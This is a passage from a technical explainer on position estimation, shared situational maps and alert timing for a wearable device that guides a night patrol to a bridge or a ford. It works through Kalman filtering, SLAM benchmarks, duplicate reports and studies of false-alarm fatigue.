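The combined figure is barely better than the fix alone, because a 40 m estimate adds little to a 10 m one. If both had been good to 10 m, the combination would have been good to 7.1 m. The shift in position matters more to the patrol. By the step count, it has already reached the turn-off to the ford, but after the correction the turn-off is still 47 m ahead, a little under a minute's walk.

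Most of a 2 per cent drift must come from an error that all the steps share, such as a stride setting that is slightly too long. Random errors in single steps mostly cancel out over about 2,700 steps of 75 cm. To build up to 40 m, each step would have to be wrong by about 77 cm, more than its own length. A better filter treats the stride length as another unknown and corrects it at the water tank too, which reduces the drift over the next stretch.

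The Kalman filter also assumes that measurement errors average out to zero, and often they don't. In *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026), radio ranging gave positions scattered around the pedestrian's true location, while satellite positions were steadier but well off to one side. Averaging reduces scatter but doesn't correct an offset. If nine satellite fixes, each rated at 10 m, share an offset of 15 m, the filter will settle on a point 15 m from the truth and report an uncertainty of about 3 m.

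### Finding a soldier without satellite signals

Hills, buildings and thick trees can block satellite signals, and an opponent can jam them. The device then has to estimate its position from inertial sensors, cameras and distances to other soldiers measured by radio.

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation. Software uses these measurements to detect each step, estimate its length and direction, and add it to the track. The 2 per cent error in the example is close to that reported in *A Black-Box Positioning Solution for Effortless Integration in Wearable Navigation* (Vu, Sung and Han, 2026) for a small body-worn module that South Korea's defence research agency helped to fund. Several people wore it round loops of 135 to 655 m on a university campus, indoors and outdoors. The largest error in distance was 1.87 per cent, and the estimated tracks ended within 3.5 m of where they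 started. The module draws about a fifth of a watt.

Tests on loops understate this method's error, however. If every stride estimate is 2 per cent too long, a walker who returns to the start still appears in the right place, because the error on the way out cancels the error on the way back. The patrol is walking one way, so its stride errors will not cancel like this. Errors in direction also matter: a track that is one degree off ends up 35 m to the side after 2 km. The stride formula that Vu and colleagues chose is about 92 per cent accurate across people with different leg lengths, so the estimated position of a soldier who skipped the calibration could be as much as 160 m out by the turn-off. A heavy load probably changes the stride too.

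If the sensor is fastened to a boot, the filter can also correct any error in speed at each step, because the foot's speed must be zero whenever it is flat on the ground. But *Pedestrian Dead Reckoning using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter* (2025) explains that the position still drifts because nothing in the boot measures where the wearer is relative to the outside world. When Vu and colleagues ran a well-known boot algorithm for comparison, its largest distance error was 5.21 per cent. The algorithm did worse outdoors on uneven ground. They used only the algorithm rather than the full boot system, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

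Results in open contests vary widely. EvAAL's *2025 Competition results* (2025) show that three-quarters of the winner's errors in the live smartphone event were smaller than 6.7 m. In an earlier contest for foot-mounted sensors, two of the entries scored 124.4 m and 293.0 m on the same measure (EvAAL, 2022).

Navigation without satellites is far more accurate in vehicles than on foot. Spatial Source's *Navigation system tested under GNSS-denial* reports an error of 7.5 m over 65 km in a night demonstration in New Mexico with jamming. That system used a gyroscope precise enough to find north from the Earth's rotation and a laser that measured speed over the ground. At 2 per cent, a walker's error over the same distance would be 1,300 m. Buyers should therefore check whether a supplier's figure for navigation without satellites was measured on foot.

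The US Army already issues a navigation set for this problem, the Dismounted Assured Positioning, Navigation and Timing System (DAPS), which combines a military GPS receiver with other sources of position. *Dismounted Assured Positioning, Navigation, and Timing System (DAPS)*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that the first version had an inertial sensor on the boot and the next version moved it inside the handheld unit. The Army tested the current version at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, in November 2023. DOT&E judged it effective and better than the old receiver where an opponent interfered with GPS, but found that its positions became less accurate under "very challenging" threats. It also asked the Army to improve how the set determines whether a GPS signal and a position are valid. The detailed results of this trial, the most relevant one on soldiers,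 are secret, so the position error in metres is not public.

#### Cameras

A headset can also track its own movement by following fixed points from one picture to the next. Engineers call this SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) when the software also builds a map and uses it to correct the track. Krishnan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SLAM under fairly realistic conditions in *Benchmarking Egocentric Visual-Inertial SLAM at City Scale*. People wearing camera glasses from Meta's Project Aria made 63 recordings in the centre of Zurich, averaging 1.5 km and 26 minutes. The researchers measured how far each system had strayed using checkpoints along the routes, surveyed to within a few centimetres.

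On the longest group of walks, the best systems that could run live put 1.7 per cent of the checkpoints within a metre of their true positions. One of these systems had about a quarter of its positions within 5 m. Aria's own software reached 75.9 per cent within a metre, but it worked from the whole recording, so it could use the end of a walk to correct the beginning. A soldier's device can't do this while the soldier is still walking.

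Natural head movement caused much of the positioning error. One system, OKVIS2, was off by 2 cm on a smooth recording made with the glasses mounted on a platform, and by 16.6 m on a recording made with them on someone's head. Low light also affected some software badly. ORB-SLAM3, using one camera and inertial sensors, placed 13.4 per cent of checkpoints within a metre of their true positions on short walks, but 0.6 per cent in the low-light recordings. Those recordings were made in central Zurich, and the patrol's track at 02:00 is probably darker.

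Even these figures understate the errors to expect on patrol. Before measuring the errors, Krishnan and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled each complete track to fit the checkpoints as well as possible, which a device in use can't do. Progress since then has been quick. In *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a newer head-worn system scored 72.4 on the same benchmark, against 75.9 for Aria's software, on a 100-point scale where an error of 1 m earns 60. Separate tests against motion-capture cameras showed that most of the newer system's remaining error was slow drift, which an occasional landmark can correct.

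#### Maps and other soldiers

The layout of the ground limits where a person can be. *Accurate Pedestrian Tracking in Urban Canyons* (2026) describes a system that combines satellite and inertial positions with knowledge of the streets. It did substantially better than satellite positioning alone on every measure except error along the street. A map shows which street a walker is on but does little to locate them along it. The patrol has the same problem, since it knows it is on the track but needs to know how far away the turn-off is.

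Radios can measure the distance between soldiers by timing signals. In *Decentralized and Fully Onboard* (2026), small drones measured their distances from each other to about 10 cm. Only two radios could measure at a time, and the whole team made 12 measurements a second. At that rate, each of the 28 pairs in a patrol of eight would get a new distance about every 2.3 seconds, which is enough at walking pace. *Distributed Relative Localization for Homogeneous Multi-Robot Systems through UWB Ranging* (2026) reports average errors of 11 to 14 cm in the relative positions of three to ten robots, which also carried lidar. Distances between people are harder to measure. *Development of Advanced Positioning Techniques of UWB/Wi-Fi RTT Ranging* describes a project that set out to characterise the errors caused by walls and by the walkers' own bodies in groups of pedestrians.

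These distances determine the shape of the patrol but not its position on the map. They still reduce drift if the soldiers' errors are independent, because averaging eight estimates that are each uncertain by 40 m cuts the uncertainty to about 14 m. But eight identical sensors using the same stride formula on the same slope will tend to be wrong in the same direction, so the gain is much smaller. Fox News reported that DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to locate squads to within 6 m without GPS by having them work with unmanned vehicles, though that figure was a goal rather than a test result.

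Firefighters are the nearest civilian comparison, since they also work in the dark and under stress. Indiana University's *First Responder Smart Firefighting Challenge* asked competitors to track people indoors to within one metre. NIST, the US standards institute, paid for the contest, and its *Saving Seconds, Saving Lives* describes a final trial with smoke, ladders and tunnels. It quotes the contest's director as saying all six teams "did well", but gives no error figures. In May 2025 NIST tested competitors' systems against more than 2,000 surveyed points on its own campus, but its *How Thousands of Tiny Dots Can Save First Responders’ Lives* concludes that no reliable tracking method exists for large buildings.

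Computing a soldier's position is easier than getting the measurements it requires. *Seamless Outdoor-Indoor Pedestrian Positioning System with GNSS/UWB/IMU Fusion* (2025) describes a chest-worn system that runs on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist's computer. A type of Kalman filter predicts the wearer's position from their steps and corrects it with satellite positions and radio distances. Indoors, the system relies on radio beacons at surveyed points, which nobody will have installed along the patrol's route.

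For a patrol without satellite positioning, it seems reasonable to plan on position errors of tens of metres after a couple of kilometres, and perhaps 10 m just after a good landmark. Before departure, the planner can reduce the error at each decision point by choosing a landmark shortly before it and giving the device a picture of that landmark.

### Maps that record objects and their relations

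A position is of little use unless the device also has a record of what is nearby. The device can store this record as a 3D scene graph, which *3D Scene Graphs* (Rotondi, Argenziano and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of nodes, each tied to a region of space, and a set of links between them. Both nodes and links can have attributes, and any part can change over time. For the patrol, the nodes would include the track, the river, the bridge and the village, and a link would record that the bridge carries the track over the river. If the bridge's state changes from "standing" to "down", software can follow the link and find that the track no longer leads across the river.

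Researchers have mostly built these graphs for robots. *Hydra* (2022) describes a system that builds a graph as fast as its sensors supply data. It could find the rooms in a building but not identify their type, such as a kitchen. *Foundations of Spatial Perception for Robotics* (2023) reports a later version that classifies rooms and ran on a four-legged robot's small onboard computer. *Khronos* (2024) added a record of how a scene changes over time, including changes while the robot is looking elsewhere. *Clio* (2024) keeps only the objects that matter for a given task, which would suit a device that already has a mission table.

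In *Describe Anything Anywhere At Any Moment*, Gorlo, Schmid and Carlone (2025) present DAAAM, a system built on Hydra and Khronos. It maps the shapes of things immediately and sends selected pictures to a larger model, which describes each object. They tested it by asking questions about recordings that lasted up to 36 minutes and covered up to 1.6 km.

| System | Speed | Accuracy | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
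| *Hydra* and its 2023 version | As fast as the sensors | Finds rooms; only the 2023 version also classifies them | Multi-core processor; NVIDIA Xavier on a walking robot |
| *Clio* | Real time | Picked the wrong object once in the robot trials | Laptop with an RTX 4090 graphics chip and 64 GB of memory |
| DAAAM, by Gorlo and colleagues | 11.6 pictures a second; descriptions about 10 seconds later | 71 per cent of descriptive questions right; locations wrong by 42 m on average | Desktop RTX 5090 graphics card |

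DAAAM's error of 42 m was smaller than its rivals' 53 to 111 m, but the researchers gave it the camera's true position throughout. On a soldier, the error in the wearer's own position would add to this. A person walks about 8 m during the ten-second delay, which is harmless when the system is locating a bridge but less so when it is locating someone who is moving. Gorlo and colleagues warn that even on that desktop card, the system may be too slow for a headset.

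They also report that the descriptions drift towards what is typical, for example by giving handles to lift doors that have none. This error is worrying for the patrol because a model could describe a bridge with a missing span as an ordinary bridge, omitting the fact the patrol most needs to know.

Work in 2026 has moved closer to using a camera worn by a person. In *Pandora* (2026), someone wearing a camera walks through a building, and a robot then uses the resulting graph to fetch things. The system works poorly on objects the wearer has only partly seen, and a soldier who glances at things in passing will see many objects that way. *EgoTrack3D* (2026) follows fixed and moving objects in first-person video, and *R4DSG* (2026) turns day-long video into records that software can search.

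Other researchers have focused on events. *GESTO* (2026) criticises most scene graphs for recording what is where but not when things happened or who was involved. *Worth Remembering* (2026) gives the example of a question about who dropped a vase, which a record of the room's current state cannot answer. A patrol leader might ask the same kind of question, such as who last saw a bridge standing and when.

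A more basic gap for this use is that most scene graph systems keep a single estimate of the world with no measure of its uncertainty, as Rotondi and colleagues found. The designer of a soldier's device would have to add the uncertainty column. Without it, software also struggles to tell whether two sightings are of the same thing. If two soldiers' devices disagree by 40 m about their positions, merging their maps could turn one bridge into two, one standing and one down. Rotondi and colleagues add that cameras reveal little about what depends on what. For example, a light switch's appearance does not show which lamp it controls. So the mission table has to record that the direct route depends on the bridge.

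### Learned models that predict what comes next

In AI research, "world model" can also mean a neural network that learns from video to predict how a scene will develop. Meta's V-JEPA is a well-known example. Its developers hide parts of a video and train the network to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts rather than their exact pixels. The network learns regularities this way, such as that a person who walks behind a wall usually comes out at the other end. Meta's researchers used a later version to control a robot arm. The model predicted the results of several possible movements, and the system chose the movement whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal.

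In a headset worn by a moving person, such a network could estimate where a walking figure will reappear in the next few seconds, or flag a view that does not match what usually comes next. It would also need the headset's motion readings, because the picture changes whenever the wearer's head turns, even if nothing outside has moved.

A video network is much less suited to tracking the bridge. It stores what it knows in millions of numerical weights and a summary of recent video, so it has no entry for the bridge where the device could record a time and a source. If someone radios that the bridge is down, a scene graph needs one changed attribute, while a video network has no obvious place to put the message. A soldier can also inspect and correct a scene graph. A few seconds of video are little help in predicting what a flood will do in an hour. A scene graph can't predict that either,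 but a designer can add a simple rule to it, such as raising the chance of damage as the river rises.

Rotondi and colleagues suggest that scene graphs could give learned models the explicit grounding they lack. If a person has to check the advice, it is probably safer to keep the explicit map as the record and treat the learned model as one more sensor. The device would add the model's output to the map as a measurement, weighted by how often the model has been right in tests.

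### The bridge, and a report that arrives twice

At 02:20 the model gives a 10 per cent chance that the bridge is down. A drone then flies over, and its onboard image classifier labels the bridge "down". In tests, the classifier gave that label to 90 per cent of fallen bridges (its hit rate) and 10 per cent of standing ones (its false alarm rate).

The bridge is only 50 per cent likely to be down, even though the classifier is right 90 per cent of the time. Of 100 bridges in the same situation, ten would be down, and the classifier would label nine of them "down". It would also give that label to nine of the 90 standing bridges. Of the 18 bridges labelled "down", half would be standing.

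This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to apply with odds. The odds that the bridge is down start at 1 to 9. The label is nine times as likely if the bridge is down as if it is standing, so the device multiplies the odds by nine and gets 1 to 1.

Now suppose the drone's operator also sends the result to company headquarters. Someone there marks the bridge as out on the shared map, and the update reaches the patrol at 02:28 with a new sender and a new time. If the software treats this update as another sighting, it multiplies the odds by nine again, and the device shows 90 per cent. A third copy would raise the figure to almost 99 per cent, although nobody has looked at the bridge since the drone did.

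At the turn-off, an estimate of 50 per cent would give the patrol leader good reason to ask for another look before 02:40. At 90 per cent, few people would ask, and the patrol would take the ford and lose 40 minutes of its margin because of one doubtful picture.

Copies can be hard to recognise because their wording may differ, as when one message reads "bridge out" and another "crossing impassable". Two devices can also reuse each other's estimates. If the patrol sends its estimate to a neighbouring unit, whose device uses it and sends back its own, each exchange raises the confidence of both estimates, even without new observations. The same thing happens when soldiers correct their positions from each other's.

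Separate observations can also partly repeat each other. If a scout on the riverbank, as reliable as the classifier, sees that the bridge is gone, the chance that it is down rises from 50 to 90 per cent. A second drone picture from the same angle adds less evidence, because anything that misled the classifier the first time, such as a shadow, is probably still there. If the classifier repeats a correct "down" 95 per cent of the time and a mistaken one 70 per cent of the time, the second label raises the chance only from 50 to about 58 per cent.

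#### Tracking where data came from

The most direct remedy is to give each original observation an identifier, such as the drone's name and the picture number, and attach it to every message that uses the observation. The device keeps a list of the identifiers it has already counted. When the shared map sends "bridge out" with the same picture number, the device records the message but does not change the odds.

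This also works when a report mixes old and new evidence. Suppose the neighbouring unit reports a 90 per cent chance that the bridge is down and lists the drone picture and its own scout as the evidence. The patrol's device has already counted the picture, so it should add only the scout's observation, which raises its estimate from 50 to 90 per cent. If it also counted the picture again, its estimate would rise to almost 99 per cent.

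The identifiers need only a few bytes, but every system along the way has to preserve them, including allied and older systems. They are usually lost in speech, because a soldier who hears about the bridge on the radio and repeats it to the device will rarely know the picture number. The device could ask whether the soldier saw the bridge personally, a quick question that would catch many copies.

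#### Covariance intersection

For estimates whose history nobody knows, Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a more cautious rule in 1997, which they called covariance intersection. Think of the certainty of an estimate as one divided by its variance. When a Kalman filter combines two estimates, it adds their certainties in full, which is right only if their errors are independent. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average:

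New certainty = w × certainty of A + (1 − w) × certainty of B

The software chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that leaves the least uncertainty. The combined position is an average of A and B, weighted by the same two terms. Julier and Uhlmann proved that if neither estimate understates its uncertainty, the combined estimate won't either, however much evidence the two share.

When both estimates are of a single quantity, this caution removes any benefit from combining them. Combining two estimates of position along the track, each accurate to 10 m, still gives 10 m, whereas the Kalman filter would give 7.1 m. Covariance intersection does better when the estimates are accurate in different directions. Suppose one device's estimate of its own position is accurate to 5 m across the track and 40 m along it, while another device's estimate of the same point is accurate to 40 m across and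 5 m along. Covariance intersection gives about 7 m in both directions, compared with the 5 m that would be possible if the two estimates were independent.

For a yes-or-no entry like the bridge, the equivalent is a weighted average of the two estimates' log-odds. Two reports of 50 per cent then stay at 50 per cent, which is correct if one is a copy of the other. But if the second report came from a scout who looked independently, the right answer is 90 per cent, and the device would understate the danger just as the patrol reached the turn-off. The cautious rule therefore suits positions that soldiers exchange all the time, because the next fix soon makes up for the lost precision. When a single report could change the route, it is worth finding out who actually saw the bridge.

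## Deciding when to warn the soldier, and how

At 02:28, on the march to the aid post, the device estimates a 50 per cent chance that the bridge is down. The patrol is 600 m, or 12 minutes' walk, from the turn-off to the ford. The patrol leader is watching the ground, listening, and keeping seven other people together in the dark. A warning now could save the delivery or send everyone on a needless detour, and either way it would break the leader's concentration.

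### From what the plan needs to a warning

Execution monitoring means comparing what is happening with what the plan requires, to detect trouble early. The device uses the mission table to list what the rest of the plan depends on. At 02:28, the direct route requires a standing bridge and an average pace above 2 km/h. The fallback requires a passable ford and a faster pace. The list gets shorter as the patrol advances. Once everyone has crossed the bridge, its collapse would affect the way home but not the delivery.

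Next, the software projects each item forward to its decision point. The patrol would reach the bridge at 03:20 but must choose its route by 02:40, so the device has to forecast before 02:40 what the patrol will find at 03:20. If the river is rising, that forecast should be more pessimistic than the estimate of current conditions.

The software then estimates the harm to the mission if an item fails. For example, walking to a missing bridge and back would make the delivery an hour late. A slower pace does no harm while the bridge is standing, so a warning about pace alone would be a nuisance.

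Finally, the device checks whether a warning can still change the outcome. A patrol that turns back at 03:00 arrives at 05:20. That is better than walking on to the missing bridge, but the useful message is now "the supplies will be late" rather than "take the ford", and the aid post needs it as much as the patrol does. The wearer also needs time to take in a warning and decide what to do. If that takes two minutes, the practical deadline for the warning is 02:38.

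### A monitor for small army units

In *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2003), Wilkins, Lee and Berry describe the Execution Assistant, a monitor of this kind that they developed for the US Army at SRI International with DARPA funding. It served commanders of battalions (400 to 600 soldiers and vehicles), companies (about 100) and platoons (about 30). A separate network supplied it with the positions of friendly troops and with sensor reports about everyone else.

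The assistant needed a plan that software could read. Wilkins and colleagues listed 62 types of task from Army field manuals, such as moving to a place, and programmed 37 of them. Each type had its own rules for what counted as going wrong. In their example, a squad of ten has to be at an objective by 07:00. Averaging the soldiers' positions can misplace the squad, because if they are strung out round a bend in the road, the average falls where nobody is standing. The number of soldiers who must be at the objective also depends on the task, since one may be enough to observe a valley but an attack may need all ten.

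They sorted alerts into eight broad kinds, which apply to the patrol as well.

| Kind of alert | What it could be on the patrol |
|---|---|
| Something the plan needs has failed | The bridge is down |
| Someone is breaking a standing rule | The patrol is about to enter the village |
| A better option has appeared | A vehicle is free to carry the supplies |
| Hostile activity | Someone reports armed men near the ford |
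| A problem or opportunity is likely later | At this pace, the ford route will soon be too slow |
| A prepared fallback now applies | The order names the ford as the alternative, and the bridge is down |
| The system itself has a fault | No reports have arrived for 20 minutes |
| News that somebody asked to have | The patrol has passed the turn-off |

The Army version issued 13 types of warning. Six concerned friendly troops: a unit out of position, a unit whose position was unknown, a missed time, two units that could not coordinate as planned, a risk of soldiers endangering each other, and an event that triggered a fallback. The rest concerned an opponent's movements, including the absence of activity anticipated in the plan. Nearly all were checks of time and place, because the network supplied little other information.

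#### The value of an alert

Simple rules produced far too many alerts, so the researchers separated the value of information, which lies in helping someone make a decision, from the value of an alert, which depends on whether drawing attention to that information is worth the interruption. News of a minor delay may be useful, but not worth interrupting a leader who is dealing with a casualty. A reminder that the ford is the fallback could still be worth giving just before the turn-off, even if the patrol leader already heard this at midnight.

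The assistant could not measure what its user was thinking about, so it used the record of recent alerts as a rough substitute. It assumed that the user remembered an alert for 12 minutes. It waited 120 seconds before repeating an alert about the same friendly unit and 90 seconds before repeating one about the same opponent. It raised an alert only if a unit was at least 30 seconds late or 150 m out of position, although a commander could adjust these limits for each task. It also merged related alerts from several subordinate units into one.

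Wilkins and colleagues tested the assistant in a simulated battle. The network passed it more than 45,000 events in the last 90 minutes, and this is how many alerts each commander received:

| Commander's level | Alerts in 90 minutes | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 73 | 74 seconds |
| Company | 36 | 2.5 minutes |
| Platoon | 7 | 13 minutes |

The researchers and their military experts judged that the assistant had caught every important situation and that fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts were not worth issuing. None of those alerts were top-priority. Alerts appeared within two seconds of the report that caused them; the requirement was five seconds.

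These results are good. Judging by the platoon's figure, a small unit's monitor may send few enough alerts to be tolerable. But the people judging the alerts were not leading soldiers across rough ground while they did so, and the researchers admit that they had no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would harm a typical user's performance. Conditions on the simulated network were also favorable, with precise positions for friendly troops and plenty of bandwidth.

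A bigger problem for the patrol is that the Army version mostly detected trouble only after it had begun. The design left room for projected failures but did not model them. A monitor that waits until a unit is 30 seconds late would not warn the patrol about the bridge until they were standing in front of it.

#### Later Army monitors

The Warfighter Associate, a later Army software agent, applied the same idea to command posts. It used a model of each staff member's job, based on doctrine, and read reports from sources such as chat rooms. It judged each report's relevance by the reader's role, the time and the place, and could then suggest a standard drill, a report to send, or a new task for a drone. In an Army trial, people working through a simulated battle with it used scarce surveillance equipment more efficiently, among other gains. Sorting by role would also help a patrol, because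 the leader needs the news about the bridge but the soldier at the rear probably doesn't.

Such tools have reached planners sooner than soldiers on foot. Kase, Hung and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning*, describe the Army's Automated Planning Framework, which compares a mission's planned progress with its actual progress. They note that Nett Warrior had no comparable help for leaders on foot. Project Odin, described in the U.S. Army's *Army researchers turn battlefield data into decision dominance tool for NGC2* (2025), tracks unit locations, fuel, maintenance, weather and terrain for commanders and their staffs. A poor alert is more disruptive to a patrol leader, who may have to stop walking to read it, than to a staff officer at a desk, who can easily ignore it.

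### What a warning is worth at the turn-off

We can calculate the value of an alert by assigning a penalty to each outcome. Suppose the penalty is 100 for a late delivery, 20 for the detour by the ford and 2 for an interruption. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Let *p* be the chance that the bridge is down, and assume that the patrol takes the ford whenever the device warns it.

Expected cost of silence = 100 × *p*

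Cost of a warning = 20 + 2 = 22

A warning is worth giving when *p* is above 22 per cent. At 02:20, the model's estimate of *p* was 10 per cent. Silence had an expected loss of 10 and a warning would have had a loss of 22, so the device should have stayed silent. At 50 per cent, silence has an expected loss of 50, so the device should warn the soldier.

The commander should set these costs, because they reflect how much the delivery matters. If a late delivery cost only 50, the break-even chance would be 44 per cent, and speaking at a 50 per cent chance would be only slightly better than staying silent. If the supplies were blood for a patient already in surgery, a late delivery might cost 1,000, and the device should speak when the chance is little more than 2 per cent.

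Wilkins and colleagues would probably distrust figures this precise. They chose a few priority levels over numerical values because exact figures from a poor model can create false confidence. Their concern is fair when the difference is between 21 and 23 per cent, but it matters less here because the two estimates are well to either side of the threshold. A designer who writes down how harmful each kind of error would be also at least gives the commander specific assumptions to dispute.

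The calculation also assumes that the patrol leader acts on every warning. If the leader acts on only a share *f* of them, each warning still interrupts the leader but saves the delivery less often, so the break-even chance rises to 20 + 2/*f* per cent. That is 24 per cent if the leader acts on half the warnings and 40 per cent if the leader acts on a tenth. A device whose warnings are often ignored therefore has to wait for a higher chance of a problem before giving one, and will have to stay silent about some real problems.

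Suggesting another check of the bridge is often better than advising "take the ford". If a drone could look again before 02:40 and would certainly be right, the patrol would detour only if the bridge was down. At a 50 per cent chance that it is down, the expected penalty would fall from 22 to 12. The leader needs time to arrange the second look, which is a reason to warn at 02:28 rather than 02:38. When the chance was 10 per cent, the device could have sent the request to the drone operator without disturbing the leader.

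### Why most warnings about rare problems are false

The bridge was already in some doubt before the drone looked at it, but most things a device checks on a march are fine. Suppose it makes 1,000 checks for obstacles along various routes, and only 10 of those checks involve a real obstacle. The device detects 90 per cent of real obstacles and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the checks where there is none.

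The device catches nine of the ten obstacles but also raises false alarms in about 50 of the 990 harmless cases. Only nine of the 59 or so alarms, or 15 per cent, are real. To make half of them real, the designer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

The term "false alarm rate" can therefore mislead. A supplier could truthfully advertise the patrol's device as having a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, even though 85 per cent of its alarms are false. Wilkins and colleagues cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86 per cent of alarms were false. That figure is comparable to the 85 per cent here because both are shares of the alarms.

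One remedy is to stop passing the detector's alarms straight to the wearer. A 15 per cent chance of an obstacle is below the 22 per cent threshold, so if false and missed warnings do the same harm as at the bridge, the device should withhold the alarm and look for more evidence. A second alarm from an equally good, independent sensor would raise the chance to 77 per cent, and the device should then warn the wearer. An alarm from the same detector matters more at a flooded bridge, where it raises the chance of trouble from 10 per cent to 67 per cent.

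Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. A detector with a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm in 20 checks, if its errors are independent. The chance is lower if one shadow causes several of the errors, but that shadow can also cause two false alarms in a row, so the device may give a false warning even if it speaks only after two consecutive alarms.

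### How well current assistants choose their moment

Since 2025, researchers have built many assistants that watch video from a head-worn camera and speak without being asked. Most of the tests involve cooking, assembly or daily life, which are easier than a patrol in some ways because the problem is usually in the camera's view. Even in these tests, choosing when to speak is still difficult.

*Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) examines two cooking benchmarks in which a model has to determine, every five seconds, whether the current step is complete and whether the cook has made a mistake. The paper compares the models with a timer that doesn't use the video. The timer raises a mistake alarm 25 seconds into every step and marks the step complete at 30 seconds. Mistake detection is measured by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of real mistakes caught and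 has a maximum of 1. On one benchmark, the timer scored 0.373 for mistakes, while the best published result was 0.27.

The timer is useless to a cook, so the result mainly shows a flaw in the test. The scoring accepts an alarm within 15 seconds of the mistake, and on the other benchmark 91 per cent of the mistake labels fall exactly at the end of a step. A supplier's accuracy figure for a soldier's device could come from a test with the same flaw. A buyer could check by asking how a plain timer, or a device that warns at every junction, would have scored on that test.

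Chen also measured how often models interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong. Qwen3.8-Max, a large commercial model, raised a false alarm in 53 per cent of the steps that contained no mistake. A much smaller model did so in 56 per cent, usually at the first check, when there was hardly anything to see.

Chen then trained the small model on pairs of moments from the same recording, each the same number of seconds into a step. Only one moment in each pair needed a response, so the model could not learn to respond based on elapsed time. Including the moments that needed no response cut the share of checks with a false alarm from 18 to 7 per cent. Because the checks are so frequent, 27 per cent of the steps done without a mistake still had at least one false alarm. On the benchmark it had not trained on, 43 per cent of the model's alarms were right, up from 20 per cent, but it caught only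 18 per cent of the mistakes. Chen read 25 of its correct alarms and found that 13 named the wrong mistake.

Assistants do worse when nobody tells them what the task is. *Vinci2* (Gong, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests them on more than 3,000 occasions for help, from safety alerts to reminders about something the wearer did days before. The assistant has to offer the right kind of help at about the right time. GPT-5-mini scored 4.7 out of 100 overall, and the researchers' own system, which adds a searchable memory, scored 8.0. On safety alerts, the kind of help closest to warning a soldier, GPT-5-mini scored 12.5 and the researchers' system scored 11.4, so the added memory brought no gain there.

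GPT-5-mini is a small model, well behind the best models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what is now possible. The test is also strict, since it counts a useful remark in the wrong category as an error. Still, the researchers attribute most of GPT-5-mini's shortfall to timing rather than the quality of its remarks.

Assistants seem to do better when they explicitly decide whether to interrupt. *MemoProAgent* (2026) describes one that searches a year of the wearer's personal records and then, as a separate step, judges whether what it found is worth an interruption as well as relevant. A case counts as correct only if the assistant also stays silent the rest of the time. The share of correct cases rose from under 10 per cent to about 38 per cent, and to 42 per cent with further training, so the assistant still got more than half of them wrong.

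Kim (2026) notes in *EgoVoice* that a reader can take in a short text almost at once, while a listener has to wait for the end of the sentence. Kim therefore measures whether the assistant finishes speaking before the wearer's next action, and finds that existing systems rarely speak at a good moment. The patrol walks about 7 m during an eight-second warning. That delay is harmless when a turn-off is 600 m away, but far too long when the warning is about a hole in the path.

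### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

People respond less to alerts when many are false or when they come too often. Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found in 2007 that an aid prone to false alarms hurt people's performance more than one prone to misses. After many false alarms, people responded less to the alarms and relied less on the aid when it was silent. In a 2017 study of on-screen reminders for primary-care doctors, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of a doctor accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each extra reminder during an appointment.

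Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that a warning aid that is right less than about 70 per cent of the time is worse than none. Unreliable aids did the most damage when people were busiest, so they are a particular risk for a patrol leader.

The 70 per cent that people often quote is a poor pass mark for rare events. In the 1,000 checks for obstacles, the device is about 95 per cent reliable because it correctly gives no warning in 940 harmless cases, yet 85 per cent of its warnings are false. A device that never gave a warning would score 99 per cent. A buyer needs to know both the share of real problems that the device catches and the share of its warnings that are real, measured when problems are as rare as they would be in actual use.

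Evidence from real work suggests that people can keep responding to real warnings despite frequent false ones. In 2009 Wickens and other researchers examined 495 warnings of possible conflicts between aircraft at US air traffic control centres. Some 45 per cent were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no sign that they were ignoring the real ones or responding more slowly. Often the controllers had already begun to move the aircraft apart before the warning came.

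The likely reason is that controllers have the aircraft on a screen in front of them and can judge a warning in seconds. The result is therefore hard to apply to the patrol leader, who can't see a bridge 2.6 km away. A soldier may tolerate many false alarms about a hazard in plain view, but the laboratory findings are probably the better guide for advice that nobody on the spot can check. When giving such advice, the device should show the evidence behind each warning so that the leader has something to judge.

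### Screen, wrist, voice or vibration

A warning also has to reach someone who is already using their eyes and ears. A head-worn display puts it directly in view. In 1999, Michelle Yeh, Wickens and colleagues asked people to find objects hidden in a simulated landscape. Markers in a see-through display helped people find the objects they expected, but made them more likely to miss things they did not expect, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. The effect was weaker when a marker was fixed to its place in the landscape than when it was fixed to the screen, and weaker still when people used a hand-held display.

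In a later experiment by the same group, published in 2003, however, people detected the marked objects better with the head-worn display than with the hand-held one, since they didn't have to look down and back up. A marker on the turn-off is therefore a good use of a headset, as long as it appears only when the patrol is near and the rest of the view stays clear. A permanent map, a drone picture and a row of status symbols would clutter the soldier's view of the path.

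Smack's choice of the wrist follows from this trade-off, though its chief executive, Andy Markoff, doesn't describe it that way. In an interview with Military Times, he compared the planned screen to the sleeve on which a quarterback reads plays at a glance. The wearer chooses when to look, so the screen never covers the ground ahead. But it can't attract attention by itself, and a lit screen at 02:30 spoils the wearer's night vision and may be visible to others. Markoff is selling the device, and he bases his case on his experience as a Marine, not on a comparison of the two designs.

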